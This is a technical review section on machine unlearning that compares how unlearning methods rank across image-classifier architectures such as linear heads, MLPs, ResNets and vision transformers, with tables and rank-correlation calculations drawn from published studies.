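### Dataset, training length and memorization

Papers that use a small model often pair it with a small dataset and a short training run. Even in the benchmark by Cadet and colleagues, where ResNet-18 appears throughout, training took 50 epochs on handwritten digits and 182 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The original model's forget accuracy was 1 point above the retrained model's on digits, 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 43 points on CIFAR-100. A study that compared an MLP on digits with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 would also be comparing an almost trivial task with a hard one.

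The difficulty of unlearning also depends on how strongly the model memorized the forget examples. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2024) measures this with a standard memorization score. An example's score is the probability that a model classifies it correctly after training on it, minus the probability when training leaves it out. An image that models classify correctly 100% of the time when trained on it and 40% of the time otherwise has a score of 0.6.

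The same image can have different scores under different architectures. A linear head may misclassify an odd photograph even after training on it, and would then give it a score near zero whether or not it was in the training set, while ResNet-18 has enough capacity to memorize it. That photograph is then easy to remove from the linear head but hard to remove from ResNet-18.

Zhao and colleagues built three forget sets of 3,000 images each, with low, medium (near 0.5) and high memorization scores. They rated each method by multiplying three numbers, one each for the forget, retain and test sets. Each number is 1 minus the accuracy gap to retraining, so a perfect match scores 1. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, doing nothing was among the best options for the least memorized set, fine-tuning was best for the middle set, and SalUn was best for the most memorized set. The best method changed with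 the forget set even though the dataset and architecture stayed the same.

Most methods did worse as memorization increased, but SalUn and random labels did better. Both sharply lower accuracy on the forget set. The resulting accuracy matches a retrained model's on highly memorized images, which the retrained model often gets wrong, but is too low on ordinary images, which it still gets right. A high rating is only weak evidence of deletion because it depends on accuracy alone. Random labels matched retraining on accuracy but failed the recovery test of Siddiqui and colleagues.

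Zhao and colleagues then used these differences to design a procedure. They split a mixed forget set into three parts by memorization score and handled the parts in turn, doing nothing for the first, fine-tuning for the second and using SalUn for the third. This scored 0.965 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.849 for fine-tuning and 0.731 for SalUn on the whole set at once. Splitting the set at random lowered the fine-tuning score to 0.712, so the benefit did not come simply from working in smaller batches.

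Their second factor was entanglement, which is high when the forget and retain sets overlap in the original network's features. The entanglement score divides the spread within the two sets by the distance between their centres. All the methods did worse when entanglement was high, with the largest drops for SalUn and random labels. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the wrong labels used by these two methods also affect predictions on retained images with similar features. On a frozen feature extractor, entanglement is the same for every head, but it can change with the architecture when networks are trained end to end.

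Later work on models that process images and text suggests that training history also matters. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared real faces and landmarks, which the models knew from pretraining, with invented ones added by fine-tuning. With identical settings, accuracy on the invented ones collapsed within the first epoch of unlearning, while accuracy on the real ones fell much more slowly. Chew and colleagues attribute this to the real ones being entangled with other useful knowledge, but the order of learning could also matter, because the models learned the invented ones last. This result is a reason not to compare a ResNet-18 image classifier trained from scratch with one that started from pretrained weights.

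### Tuning budgets

Changing only the learning rate can reverse a ranking. Chew and colleagues compared two unlearning methods, KL Min and RMU, on the same 7-billion-parameter model. At a learning rate of 0.00001, RMU performed clearly better and KL Min seemed to do nothing. At 0.00005, KL Min performed better by a wide margin. If a study used the first rate on one architecture and the second on another, the reversal would look like an effect of architecture.

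Cadet and colleagues tuned every method with three searches of 100 trials each, starting each search from a model with different initial weights. They chose the settings that best matched a retrained model's accuracies and resisted a membership attack. This is reasonable in a benchmark, but a company that wants to avoid retraining would have no retrained model to tune against. Alon and Dar's validation score doesn't require one, so it is closer to what someone could use in practice.

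Even with equal tuning budgets, a method with fewer settings has an advantage, because a hundred trials cover the values of one step size much better than the combinations of six interacting settings. Plotting the best score against the number of trials would show whether a method was still improving when its budget ran out.

### Adding one change at a time

A controlled comparison would use the same images for a series of models, with one main change at each step. The first three models use a ResNet-18 with group normalization, pretrained on other data, as the feature network.

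| Model | What the step adds |
|---|---|
| Linear head on frozen features | – |
| Hidden layers on the same frozen features | nonconvex loss |
| The same network with trainable feature layers | features that depend on the forget set |
| The same design with batch normalization | running statistics |

Some steps between models change more than one thing. Adding hidden layers also adds capacity, so the layers in the second model should be wide enough to fit the whole training set. Otherwise, spare capacity might first appear in the third model and look like an effect of learned features. Changing the normalization also changes how the network trains, but recalculating the normalization statistics with the weights fixed can separate the two effects. A fifth model, trained from random weights, would show whether pretraining matters.

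The experiment could then proceed as follows:

1. Fix the dataset and draw several forget sets, both random samples and whole classes, and use them for every model. Estimate memorization separately for each architecture. Zhao and colleagues got similar results from a cheaper substitute based on the model's confidence.
2. Train several original and retrained models for each architecture, with the same number of epochs and the same recipe for both. Keep some retrained models aside and score them as if they were unlearned, to measure the noise in the reference itself. Score the untouched original models too. If they do as well as the unlearned ones, the task is too easy to rank anything.
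3. Tune every method separately on every architecture with the same number of trials, then fix the settings and run the final comparison on new seeds. With the budget of Cadet and colleagues (300 trials and ten final runs), five methods on four architectures would take 6,200 unlearning runs for each forget set.
4. Start all the methods from the same original models. Use a small pilot to estimate the two variances, and choose the number of seeds from those. Unlearning costs much less than training, so a few runs per original model are usually worthwhile. For Bad Teacher and UNSIR, Lanyon and colleagues recommend three or four.
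5. Report every gap with its interval, and calculate how much the difference between each pair of methods changes from one architecture to the next. Tau-b can then summarize the pattern.

In their depth comparison, Basaran and colleagues also added layers one at a time, but they tested only versions of a single Newton update. Their results therefore cannot show whether that update would swap ranks with fine-tuning or NegGrad+.

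## Does the order of methods hold across architectures?

We found no published study that runs the same unlearning methods on a linear head, MLPs of increasing depth and ResNet-18. The evidence comes from partial comparisons, most of them between deep networks. The order of the methods hardly changes among ResNets of different depths. It changes a good deal between ResNet-18 and a transformer or a small convolutional network, though often not much more than it does between datasets. We found the least evidence on whether the order holds between a linear head and a deep network.

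The values of Kendall's tau in this section are our calculations from the averages in published tables.

### ResNets of different depths

The closest agreement comes from Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, who compared six methods on CIFAR-10 using ResNets with 44, 56 and 110 layers. (The NeurIPS conference accepted a later version in 2025 under the title *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*.)

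Tu and colleagues measured how well an attacker can tell forgotten images from unseen ones, correcting for a flaw in ordinary membership attacks. An attacker might label 60% of the images in set A as forgotten, and 50% of those in set B, simply because of how the images look. If A is the forget set and B the test set, the attacker seems to have a 10-point advantage even against a retrained model. Tu and colleagues therefore swapped the two sets, repeated the experiment and averaged the two results. A retrained model has seen neither set, so the attacker's advantage becomes −10 points after the swap and the average is zero. "Unlearning quality" is 1 minus the absolute value of this average for the strongest of several attacks, and retraining scores almost exactly 1.

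| Method | ResNet-44 | ResNet-56 | ResNet-110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.939 | 0.935 | 0.968 |
| Fisher forgetting | 0.847 | 0.832 | 0.895 |
| SalUn | 0.716 | 0.692 | 0.672 |
| Negative gradient | 0.562 | 0.537 | 0.520 |
| Retraining the final layer | 0.497 | 0.473 | 0.476 |
| Fine-tuning the final layer | 0.495 | 0.471 | 0.477 |

The methods rank in the same order on the first two networks, so the rank correlation, tau, is 1. On ResNet-110 the last two methods swap places, which lowers tau to 0.87, but their scores differ by only 0.001, far less than the variation of about 0.04 between runs. The scores are also stable, and none changes by more than 0.07 from one network to another.

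The agreement across the three networks occurred under favourable conditions. The networks use the same kind of building block and the same data, and each result averages three models per split. The attacks also needed so much data of their own that only about 30% of CIFAR-10 was left for training.

*Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* found a similarly stable result across ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, but compared only its own method, SRAGU, with AGU, the baseline SRAGU was meant to improve. The forget set was an adversarially chosen 30% of the data, and both methods had the same compute budget and stopping rule. Over five seeds, SRAGU's predictions were about five to six times closer to the reference than AGU's on both networks. AGU's prediction error barely changed, from 0.162 on ResNet-18 to 0.170 on ResNet-34.

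With only two methods, the orders on two networks would agree half the time even if they were unrelated. SRAGU's gain was not limited to ResNet-18, which answers the concern about "architecture overfitting" raised in the paper, at least for two closely related networks. The test doesn't show how other methods would rank, and the people who ran it also designed SRAGU, the method that did better.

*Models Designed to Forget* (2026) reports similar agreement for transformers. Its main experiments use ViT-Tiny, and rerunning all the methods on the larger ViT-Base showed the same trends.

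### ResNet-18 and a vision transformer

Cadet and colleagues made the most careful comparison available between two kinds of network. They ran their 18 methods on ResNet-18 and on TinyViT, a compact vision transformer that differs from ResNet-18 in more than depth but has about the same number of weights (11 million). They tuned every method separately for each combination of network and dataset, with 300 trials, and averaged the results over ten original models.

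Seven of the methods came from a public unlearning contest in 2023, and four of those appear in the table below. Masked Small Gradients resets the weights with the smallest gradients, and Convolution Transpose transposes the convolution filters. Both then train on the retain set. Confuse-Finetune-Weaken adds noise to the convolutional layers before fine-tuning and again towards the end. Repeated Noise Injection resets the final layer and adds noise several times during training.

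The table shows the number of datasets on which each method was in the best of the three performance groups, first for how closely its accuracies matched those of a retrained model and then for resistance to a membership attack. ResNet-18 has five datasets and TinyViT has four, because only ResNet-18 was tested on photographs of faces.

| Method | Accuracy, ResNet-18 (of 5) | Accuracy, TinyViT (of 4) | Attack, ResNet-18 (of 5) | Attack, TinyViT (of 4) |
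|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked Small Gradients | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Convolution Transpose | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Fine-tuning | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Confuse-Finetune-Weaken | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| SalUn | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Random labels | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| NegGrad+ | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| SCRUB | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Repeated Noise Injection | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Bad Teacher | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

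Masked Small Gradients and Convolution Transpose resisted the attack on every dataset with both networks. Convolution Transpose can work on TinyViT because that transformer contains some convolutions. At the other end, gradient ascent never reached the best group, and Fisher forgetting never produced a full set of usable models. (In the comparison by Tu and colleagues, Fisher forgetting came second, so its failure here may have as much to do with implementation or settings as with the method itself.)

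Other methods performed differently on TinyViT than on ResNet-18. Repeated Noise Injection and NegGrad+ resisted the attack much less reliably on TinyViT, and SCRUB matched retraining less often. Confuse-Finetune-Weaken matched accuracy better on TinyViT but resisted the attack less well. The contest winner, Forget-Contrast-Strengthen, was in the best accuracy group on four of five datasets with ResNet-18 but on only two of four with TinyViT.

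The accuracy rankings on ResNet-18 and TinyViT agree fairly well across all 18 methods, with a tau-b of 0.66. But most of this agreement comes from methods that do badly on both networks. Among the 11 methods that rank highest on ResNet-18, tau-b is only 0.07. Leaving out the weakest methods would lower tau-b somewhat in any case, because it removes the pairs that are easiest to order. Even so, the ResNet-18 results would have helped someone rule out bad methods for TinyViT but hardly helped them choose among the good ones.

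The groups do not show how greatly the gap to retraining can change between architectures. For Masked Small Gradients on CIFAR-100, the summed accuracy deviation from retraining was 0.71 on ResNet-18 but only 0.15 on TinyViT. Its test accuracy on ResNet-18 fell to 38%, against 55% for retraining. SCRUB's deviation was instead smaller on ResNet-18 (0.15) than on TinyViT (0.35), because its accuracy on the retain set was 97% on ResNet-18 and 77% on TinyViT. The membership attack also identified very different images on the two networks, especially after SCRUB.

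### Larger networks: similar order, very different gaps

*Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) shows that a stable order of methods guarantees little. The study removed 100 randomly chosen classes from ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested seven methods on ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-T (a newer convolutional network) and Swin-T (a vision transformer). A grid search set each method's learning rate and number of epochs, and the ResNet-50 results average five runs.

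The average gap covers four accuracies, for the forgotten and retained classes on both training and test images. The table uses averages recalculated from the published accuracies, because a few of the printed differences contain arithmetic errors. The largest error, ten points, would put SCRUB ahead of fine-tuning on Swin-T. Pseudo-labelling trains the network on the forget images with substitute labels. The CU method also uses the retain set.

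| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-T | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labelling | 1.7 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| CU | 2.2 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| SCRUB | 5.2 | 43.4 | 32.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 6.1 | 36.4 | 30.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 33.0 | 43.3 | 42.8 |
| SalUn | 33.1 | 43.4 | 42.1 |
| Random labels | 34.0 | 43.3 | 42.1 |

Pseudo-labelling and CU come first and second on all three networks. If the four methods near 43 points on ConvNeXt-T count as tied, the tau-b values are between about 0.7 and 0.9. But SCRUB's gap is eight times as large on ConvNeXt-T as on ResNet-50, and fine-tuning's is six times as large. Ranks alone don't show how much worse fine-tuning does on ConvNeXt-T, where it left accuracy on the forgotten training images at 79%, compared with 10% on ResNet-50.

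Differences in training, rather than architecture, may be the cause. ResNet-50 trained from random weights for 182 epochs, while the other two networks started from weights pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K collection, trained for only 30 epochs, and used a different optimizer. Pretrained features may separate the forgotten classes so well that further training on the other classes barely disturbs that separation.

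SCRUB also failed on more than one network. On ConvNeXt-T, it reduced accuracy on the retained classes to 0.1%. On ResNet-50, its average gap rose from 5.2 to 38.0 points when the 100 forgotten classes were changed from random ones to those most similar to another dataset of household objects, with the same settings. The paper suggests that SCRUB becomes unstable because its objective rewards moving ever further from the teacher on the forget set. An unsuitable step size could trigger this instability on any of these networks.

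Random labels and SalUn did far worse in *Are We Truly Forgetting?* than in the benchmark by Cadet and colleagues, but the procedures also differ. In *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, random labelling trains on the forget set alone, which probably explains why accuracy on the retained classes collapsed. Cadet and colleagues train on the retain set at the same time. Methods with the same name in two papers can therefore be too different to compare across architectures.

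The order also depends on the measure. Fine-tuning ranks first on ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T by the study's feature-based score, although it caused the least forgetting of the seven methods.

Two studies outside image classification also find that architecture affects the size of the gap. One of them, *PrivacyCD* (2025), applied a single unlearning method to three models that estimate what students know from their answers. When it removed 1% of one dataset, a membership attack scored 0.486, 0.518 and 0.607 on the three models, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The paper attributes the weakest result, 0.607, to complicated interactions between the parts of that model. Because the experiment tested only one method, it can't show whether the order of methods would change across architectures.

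*TraceHiding* (2025) compared several methods on records of people's movements, using recurrent networks, transformers and a graph network. Fine-tuning came last on every model, with an unlearning accuracy between 35% and 46%. On the graph network, NegGrad+ and SCRUB reached 100%, but that is a success only if a retrained model would also get every forgotten example wrong. Similarly, fine-tuning changed the fewest predictions on every model, but it was not necessarily the furthest from retraining.

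### From a small convolutional network to ResNet-18

*Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation* covers more of the range from simple to deep models. It tests both LeNet-5, a small network with two convolutional layers, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. It also tests an MLP and VGG19, a deep convolutional network, but on other data.

The paper's own method, IAU, is the influence update without the inverse curvature matrix, which leaves gradient ascent on the forget set. It adds gradient descent on the retain set to limit the damage, which makes it a single step of the same kind as NegGrad+. IAU also changes how the original model is trained, by penalizing the size of each example's gradient so that no single deletion requires a very large step. Unrolling SGD, another method in the comparison, also uses a special training loss, so the methods don't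 all start from the same original model.

Each experiment deleted a random 5% of the training data. The table gives the gap to retraining in percentage points, first for CIFAR-10 and then for house numbers. The attack gap is the difference in a membership attack's success rate on the forget set.

| Method | Test accuracy gap, LeNet-5 | Test accuracy gap, ResNet-18 | Attack gap, LeNet-5 | Attack gap, ResNet-18 |
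|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesiac | 0.51 / 0.04 | 5.13 / 1.64 | 3.21 / 1.67 | 64.80 / 20.95 |
| Unrolling SGD | 0.80 / 5.16 | 1.52 / 0.07 | 2.27 / 6.17 | 13.98 / 4.99 |
| Fisher forgetting | 0.61 / 4.53 | 1.51 / 0.02 | 8.08 / 4.75 | 24.74 / 5.04 |
| IAU | 1.31 / 0.09 | 0.42 / 0.74 | 5.21 / 2.46 | 20.10 / 3.10 |
| Bad Teacher | 1.38 / 3.10 | 0.98 / 0.01 | 6.11 / 2.17 | 64.93 / 4.26 |

Ranked by test accuracy, the methods come closer to a reversed order than to the same order when LeNet-5 is compared with ResNet-18, with a tau of −0.6 on CIFAR-10 and −0.4 on house numbers. For the attack gap, tau is 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and −0.2 on house numbers. With only five methods, none of these values would be unusual for two unrelated rankings. Some of the reversals may be noise, because the paper averages ten runs without reporting their spread and doesn't describe how the competing methods were tuned. On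 CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, for example, Fisher forgetting is ahead of Unrolling SGD by 0.01 points.

Amnesiac, which gives the forget images random wrong labels, accounts for much of the disagreement. With both datasets, it had the smallest test accuracy gap on LeNet-5 and the largest on ResNet-18. Its rank on the attack gap also dropped with both datasets. Without Amnesiac, tau rises to −0.33 and 0 on test accuracy, and to 0.67 and 0.33 on the attack gap.

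Spare capacity could explain the change. LeNet-5 may be too small to fit many random labels, so training on them makes its predictions only a little less certain. ResNet-18 can fit the wrong labels almost perfectly, and its confident mistakes then reveal which images it was trained to forget.

However, random labels don't always affect ResNet-18 this way. In the benchmark by Cadet and colleagues, a membership attack on a ResNet-18 did no better than guessing after random labelling on CIFAR-10. That version of random labelling drew new labels every epoch, also trained on the retain set, and used settings chosen partly to resist the attack. The drop in Amnesiac's rank may therefore depend on its settings as well as on the network.

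IAU ranks first overall in the paper's own comparison for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but that ranking includes speed. On the attack gap alone, IAU is second to Unrolling SGD. Fisher forgetting took 3,078 seconds in the same experiment, about seven times as long as retraining.

The attack gaps changed even where the methods stayed in the same order. Unrolling SGD had the smallest gap on CIFAR-10 with both networks, but its gap grew from 2 to 14 points. On house numbers, its gap shrank slightly.

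### Architecture compared with dataset

A low tau between two architectures is stronger evidence that architecture affects the order of methods if that order is stable across datasets on a single architecture. Three of the studies tested the same methods on several datasets with the same network, so their tables show whether it is. For Cadet and colleagues, the tau between datasets uses the accuracy deviations on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for the 14 methods with results in all four experiments.

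| Study | Tau, same data and different architecture | Tau, same architecture and different data |
|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues, ResNets | 0.87 to 1 | 0.73 |
| Cadet and colleagues, ResNet-18 and TinyViT | 0.23 on both datasets | 0.24 for ResNet-18, 0.56 for TinyViT |
| *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation*, LeNet-5 and ResNet-18 | −0.6 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 |

Cadet and colleagues found that replacing ResNet-18 with TinyViT changed the ranking of methods about as much as replacing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 did on ResNet-18. Tu and colleagues found that changing the dataset affected the ranking more than adding dozens of layers did. Increasing the forget set from 10% to 40% of the training data also changed the ranking, moving SSD from first place to third on a ResNet-20.

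Only the comparison of LeNet-5 with ResNet-18 suggests that architecture affects the rankings more than the dataset does, and one method strongly influences that result. The low values in the table are therefore stronger evidence that rankings are fragile in general than that architecture in particular reorders the methods.

Repeating an experiment with the same network and data would show how much of the disagreement is noise. Tu and colleagues report what appear to be two such runs, both with a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a forget set of 10%. The methods ranked in the same order apart from a tie for last place, but the score for retraining the final layer was 0.51 in one run and 0.63 in the other. That difference is larger than any between their deeper networks, so the order of the methods seems easier to reproduce than the size of the gaps between them.

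### MLPs and ResNet-18

Two studies ran the same methods on an MLP and on ResNet-18, but both changed the dataset at the same time.

*Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation* used a three-layer MLP on purchase records. Unrolling SGD had the smallest attack gap (7.9 points), followed by IAU (8.2), Amnesiac (13.2) and Bad Teacher (24.3). This order is identical to the one for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (tau of 1) but uncorrelated with the one for ResNet-18 on house numbers (tau of 0). Whether the order seems to hold across architectures therefore depends on which image dataset is used for ResNet-18. Four methods are too few for a firm result, since even identical orders have a p-value of 0.08.

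VGG19 on CIFAR-100 gives yet another order. Unrolling SGD, which had the smallest attack gap on the MLP, had the largest on VGG19, at 68 points. IAU had the smallest attack gap there but the largest gap in test accuracy.

The other study, by Zhang and colleagues, tests damped Newton updates. Ranking its five methods by their gap in forget accuracy gives a tau of 0.6 between the MLP and All-CNN and 0 between the MLP and ResNet-18. The second value is low mainly because NegGrad+ fell from first on the MLP to last on ResNet-18. But the gaps on the MLP were no larger than the variation between seeds, so the MLP order is not a reliable basis for comparison.

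### Linear heads and ResNet-18

Like the depth comparison by Basaran and colleagues, the linear experiment by Tu and colleagues covers only one method, the certified removal of Guo and colleagues. On the task of telling handwritten 3s from 8s, certified removal gave the attacker an advantage of 0.003 to 0.010, depending on the privacy setting, compared with 0.002 for retraining. Certified removal's unlearning quality was therefore at least 0.99.

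Much of the apparent benefit of linearity may come from handwritten digits being an easy dataset. All six methods scored between 0.976 and 0.998 on the digits even with a ResNet-20, while the ResNets in the first table of this section scored between 0.47 and 0.97 on CIFAR-10.

*Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* deleted a random tenth of CIFAR-10 from a linear head, and Cadet and colleagues did the same with ResNet-18, so the two studies' results can be roughly compared. The table gives each method's accuracy minus that of the retrained model, in percentage points.

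| Method | Linear head, test / forget | ResNet-18, test / forget |
|---|---|---|
| Newton or influence update | −2 / −4 | −3 / +7 |
| Gradient ascent | −20 / −21 | −6 / +2 |
| Random labels | −51 / −51 | −3 / +6 |
| No unlearning | – | −2 / +9 |

The Newton update is clearly the best of the three on the linear head. On ResNet-18, the influence update changes the network little, lowering forget accuracy by only two points. Random labelling does disastrously on the linear head and acceptably on ResNet-18, but this difference is not evidence about architecture, because the linear experiment gave it no access to the retain set. Gradient ascent, which does not use the retain set in either study, does less damage on ResNet-18, where it also had 300 tuning trials.

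The influence update's other results with deep networks are worse. It failed to produce a full set of usable models for six of the nine combinations of network and dataset that Cadet and colleagues tested, including all four with TinyViT. It was in a best group only for accuracy on photographs of faces, where its accuracies matched the original network's. The attack succeeded 69% of the time on that network, with or without the update.

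Curvature-based updates are therefore the most likely example of a method that works on linear heads but fails on deep networks because of the architecture. They can match retraining almost exactly when the loss is convex, but the version Cadet and colleagues tested was among the least reliable methods on ResNet-18 and TinyViT. However, the two studies ran different algorithms. The linear experiment inverted an estimate of the full curvature matrix, while Cadet and colleagues used an approximation built from first-order gradients, which takes less compute. Running both on a linear head would show how much of the failure comes from the approximation and how much from the network.
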